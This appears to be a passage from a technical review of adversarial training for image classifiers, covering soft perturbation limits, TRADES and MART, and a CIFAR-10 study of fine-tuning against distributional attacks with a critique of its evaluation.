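Birrell and Shen prove that if the loss never rises faster than $K$ per unit of distance and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared distance beyond the limit, softening the limit changes the attacker's best result on any image by at most $K^2/(4\lambda)$. For example, suppose the loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit of distance at the limit, and the penalty is 100 times the squared distance beyond it. The attacker does best by going 0.01 past the limit, which adds 0.02 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 0.01, for a net gain of 0.01.

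TRADES and MART fit the same framework with one adjustment. Both compare a perturbed image with the original, so the original has to stay available while the attacker changes the copy. Birrell and Shen therefore treat the original as part of the label, which the attacker can't alter.

According to Birrell and Shen, Bui and colleagues found that training with a soft limit on perturbation size made networks more robust than training with a hard limit. Later work improved robustness further by giving more weight to the perturbed images that the network handled worst. The soft-limit result is encouraging for the idea behind WRM, since the gain comes from replacing a hard limit with a penalty. But a soft limit also makes some training perturbations larger, so a fair comparison should allow slightly larger perturbations under the hard limit too.

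### Fine-tuning against a distributional attack

The 2025 paper by Bai and colleagues is the most direct test of training against a limit on the average perturbation size. They took five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted pointwise attacks and trained them briefly with a distributional version of TRADES. This version keeps the two terms of the TRADES loss but limits the average squared perturbation size, so the attacker can share an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 across images.

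The attack uses the modified score ratio because it ignores misclassified images. The weight update uses cross-entropy instead, with $\beta=6$, because the score ratio would give no signal from those images, which matter most for training.

Fine-tuning lasted up to 20 passes through 40,000 of the original training images. Another 10,000 images served to choose the best pass. Before training, Bai and colleagues either reset the last layer and trained only that, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. The table shows the best result for each network:

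| Original training | Ordinary images | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| A 2024 method, no extra images | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
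| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Distributional accuracy rose by 1 to 10 points for all five networks. Pointwise accuracy rose for the two networks trained without extra images and fell for the other three. Bai and colleagues attribute the drops to those three networks having learned from far more images than the fine-tuning used. Every network lost some accuracy on ordinary images, including 3.6 points for the one trained with extra photographs.

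Each network's best result is the best of eight settings, but that selection doesn't explain the gain for TRADES, because all four settings that trained the whole network improved both kinds of robustness. The four that trained only the last layer reduced both. For the networks with synthetic data, the best results came from training only the last layer. One of these networks fell to 18.69% distributional accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained all its layers with a high learning rate, so the method needs careful tuning.

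It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the distributional attacker, because the paper has no run in which the same networks got 20 more passes of ordinary TRADES. Extra training, a new learning rate and the choice of the best pass could all have helped, particularly with pointwise accuracy. But distributional accuracy rose much more than pointwise accuracy, which suggests that the new attacker had an effect of its own.

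The tests are also fairly weak because the attacks use only 20 steps. Before fine-tuning, the TRADES network had 57.05% accuracy under the 20-step pointwise attack but 53.08% under AutoAttack. That four-point difference is larger than the reported pointwise gain of 2.9 points. The same attack was used before and after fine-tuning, so some of the error should cancel out, but the gain could still shrink or disappear under AutoAttack. The distributional gain is 7.5 points, which is larger than the three points by which the 20-step result exceeded the earlier 50-step result.

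A bigger concern is that the networks were tested with the same kind of distributional attack they were trained on. Networks trained on FGM have shown how misleading such a test can be. Le and colleagues' attack would be a much better test because it searches for mistakes in a different way. In a comparison on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered accuracy by 12 to 25 points more than Bai and colleagues' attack did.
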